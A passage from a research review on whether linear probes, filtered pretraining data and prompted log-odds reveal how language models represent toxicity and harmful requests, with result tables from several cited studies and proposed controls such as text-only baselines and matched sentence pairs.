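| Source removed | Data left | SBIC | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 84.1 |
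| Social media | 98.8% | 90.9 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 84.9 |
| Books | 93.1% | 89.9 | 90.3 | 87.1 | 82.6 |
| OpenWeb (web pages) | 93.1% | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 82.5 |
| Academic texts | 87.1% | 90.7 | 91.0 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 73.1% | 89.9 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 82.4 |

Removing books or web pages, which contained the most toxic text, lowered the scores most. But even removing Common Crawl, which made up over a quarter of the data, lowered them by only 0.8 to 3.4 points. Fine-tuning may have hidden a larger difference by teaching every model much of what the task required.

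These experiments also don't separate knowledge of toxicity from general ability as well as the 4chan experiment does. Removing books or Common Crawl also made the models worse at answering ordinary questions, though removing academic texts did not. The strictest toxicity filter lowered average performance on ordinary questions by 2.7%, while the inverse filter raised it by 1.7%. Some of the change in toxicity identification could therefore come from a change in general ability.

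In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and passages from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Yet when later trained to refuse medical questions, the models generalised better than an unfiltered model did. A model can thus learn to recognise a subject from examples without knowing much about it, which is another reason for caution about fine-tuned scores.

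*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering could keep a model from learning about biological threats, and speculated that toxic behaviour is harder to prevent this way because it requires no precise knowledge. That would fit the small effects of filtering on probes and fine-tuned models. A model can learn what an insult is from ordinary novels and news, but instructions for a dangerous experiment appear in far fewer places.

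### What a probe may be detecting

A probe has thousands of weights, so it can learn a lot from its labels. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested what probes learn when they classify requests as malicious or harmless. It used instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and studied requests for dangerous help rather than toxic comments.

The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was more than 95% accurate in most cases. On other datasets, the probes found between 0% and 43% of the malicious requests. These results use a fixed threshold, so the probes may have ranked the requests better than the figures suggest.

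Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each request, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased the same requests, the probes they retested classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of malicious requests in those datasets.

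In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) obtained a more mixed result with four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. He trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe requests in which both kinds contain alarming words. One of the safe requests is about how to kill a Python process. He also trained classifiers on the text alone.

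| Base model | Probe AUC, XSTest | Probe AUC, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 |

On XSTest, every probe was far better than the text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, which the probes were not trained on, the Llama probe lost most of this advantage. Its AUC of 0.669 corresponds to a best accuracy of about 62% on balanced data, under the usual assumption that scores are normally distributed, compared with 60% for the text-only classifier. The probe for the largest Qwen model kept its advantage, with an estimated best accuracy of about 76%.

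The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but aren't. Changing the threshold couldn't make the probes reliable across datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

Tsatsos then applied the probes trained on the base models, unchanged, to the instruction-tuned versions of those models. On XSTest, the AUC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. New probes trained on the tuned models scored only 0.016 to 0.052 higher than the original probes on the base models. In these model families, most of what a probe can detect was therefore present before instruction tuning.

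### Controls for a toxicity probe

The most basic control is a text-only classifier trained on the same labels as the probe. A fixed word list is a second baseline, since one did about as well as GPT-2 on SBIC and better on Civility. If a probe does no better than these on new data, its accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents toxicity. If it does better, the model has computed something beyond simple word counts.

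John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check in 2019, the control task, which assigns each word an arbitrary label. A probe that learns these labels easily has enough capacity to succeed without a meaningful representation. For toxicity, a researcher could also train the same kind of probe to predict which group a comment mentions. If the two probes' directions closely matched, the toxicity probe might mostly be detecting the topic.

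Pairs of similar texts can test this more directly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of cause and effect, requires a readout to reverse its answer when the causal direction is reversed in an otherwise matched example, and requires readouts along random directions to perform at chance. A comparable toxicity test would pair "People like them ruin every neighbourhood" with "People like them improve every neighbourhood", which keeps the group, the length and most of the words the same.

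Implicit hate is a good test because it contains few slurs or swear words. Researchers should train the probe on openly abusive comments and test it on veiled ones. The OLMo-1B probes partly address the problem because their dataset, ToxiGen, contains toxic and harmless statements about the same groups. But the researchers both trained and tested those probes on ToxiGen, so the probes could have learned patterns specific to GPT-3, which generated the statements.

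*HatePrototypes* (2025) examines transfer between explicit and implicit hate. It averages the representations of as few as 50 examples per class and assigns a new text to the class whose average is closest. This method substantially improved results on unfamiliar datasets. But the representations came from fine-tuned models, so the study doesn't show whether the base models had the same structure.

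### Probed and prompted answers from the same model

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use when it answers a question, so the most informative comparison is between a probe, the model's log-odds and the model's answers on the same texts. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) made this comparison for logical conclusions in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave instruction-tuned Qwen3 models 1,200 conclusions, half of which did follow from a list of premises, and asked whether each one followed.

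| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, choosing the likelier of "YES" and "NO" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the log-odds | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the log-odds with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The smallest model's log-odds ranked the conclusions well, but they averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so with the usual threshold of zero the model answered "YES" every time. The probe was 89.8% accurate, almost 40 points better than those answers. Fitting one threshold to the log-odds recovered 31 of those points, and the other nine or so came from the probe's better ranking.

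That probe did much better than text-only baselines, whose AUC was at most 0.759. It still relied partly on how plausible a conclusion sounded, because the conclusion alone gave an AUC of 0.817. A toxicity probe could have the same weakness if toxic and harmless comments differ in style.

The base version of the smallest model also answered "YES" to nearly everything, although the AUC of its log-odds was 0.91. Instruction tuning was therefore not the original cause of the bias. The four-billion-parameter base model didn't have the bias and was 91.4% accurate without any correction.

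Across 90 combinations of models, wordings, label words and option orders, accuracy depended mostly on how far the average log-odds were from zero. Calibration with a content-free input raised the smallest model's accuracy to only 55.9%, compared with 81.0% with a fitted threshold. Arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" caused ranking errors instead. In one case, the four-billion-parameter model's AUC fell to 0.03, which means its ranking was almost completely reversed.

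A poor threshold doesn't explain every gap between probes and answers. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of geometric relations, content-free calibration narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested whether models track who performs an action in a complex sentence. For a 14-billion-parameter model, a probe scored 1.000, while the model's answers and a readout through its output layer both scored 0.792, so the output layer did not recover some of the information that the probe found.

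The size of such a gap is also hard to interpret when only the probe has learned from many labels. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified the capabilities a request requires with 94.0% accuracy, while prompted answers with four demonstrations reached 68.0%. A probe trained on many labelled examples has an advantage over a prompt with four, whatever the model knows. The learned prompts that raised GPT2-large's accuracy on toxicity had the same advantage over an ordinary question.

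In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared prompting with activation probes for detecting offensive content. They used an instruction-tuned version of ChatGPT-4o and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. Asking the model for a "Yes" or "No" answer without demonstrations was a reasonable baseline, but probes did substantially better when trained on enough labelled examples.

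Tillman and Mossing got good results with fewer labels by adding the question to the passage and training the probe on the activations that followed. Prompt wording can therefore affect probes too. Unlike a probe on the passage alone, which tests what the model computes without a question, a probe trained this way also tests how the model processes the question.

The OLMo-1B experiment produced prompted answers and probes for the same base models on ToxiGen, but the researchers compared each measure only across training mixtures. Toxicity research still needs a comparison of the AUCs of the log-odds, a probe and a text-only classifier on the same unseen comments. If the log-odds ranked comments nearly as well as the probe, and both did much better than the text-only classifier, the main problem with the prompt would be its threshold. If the probe did well but the log-odds were near chance,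 that would suggest that the model has relevant information that the prompt doesn't elicit.
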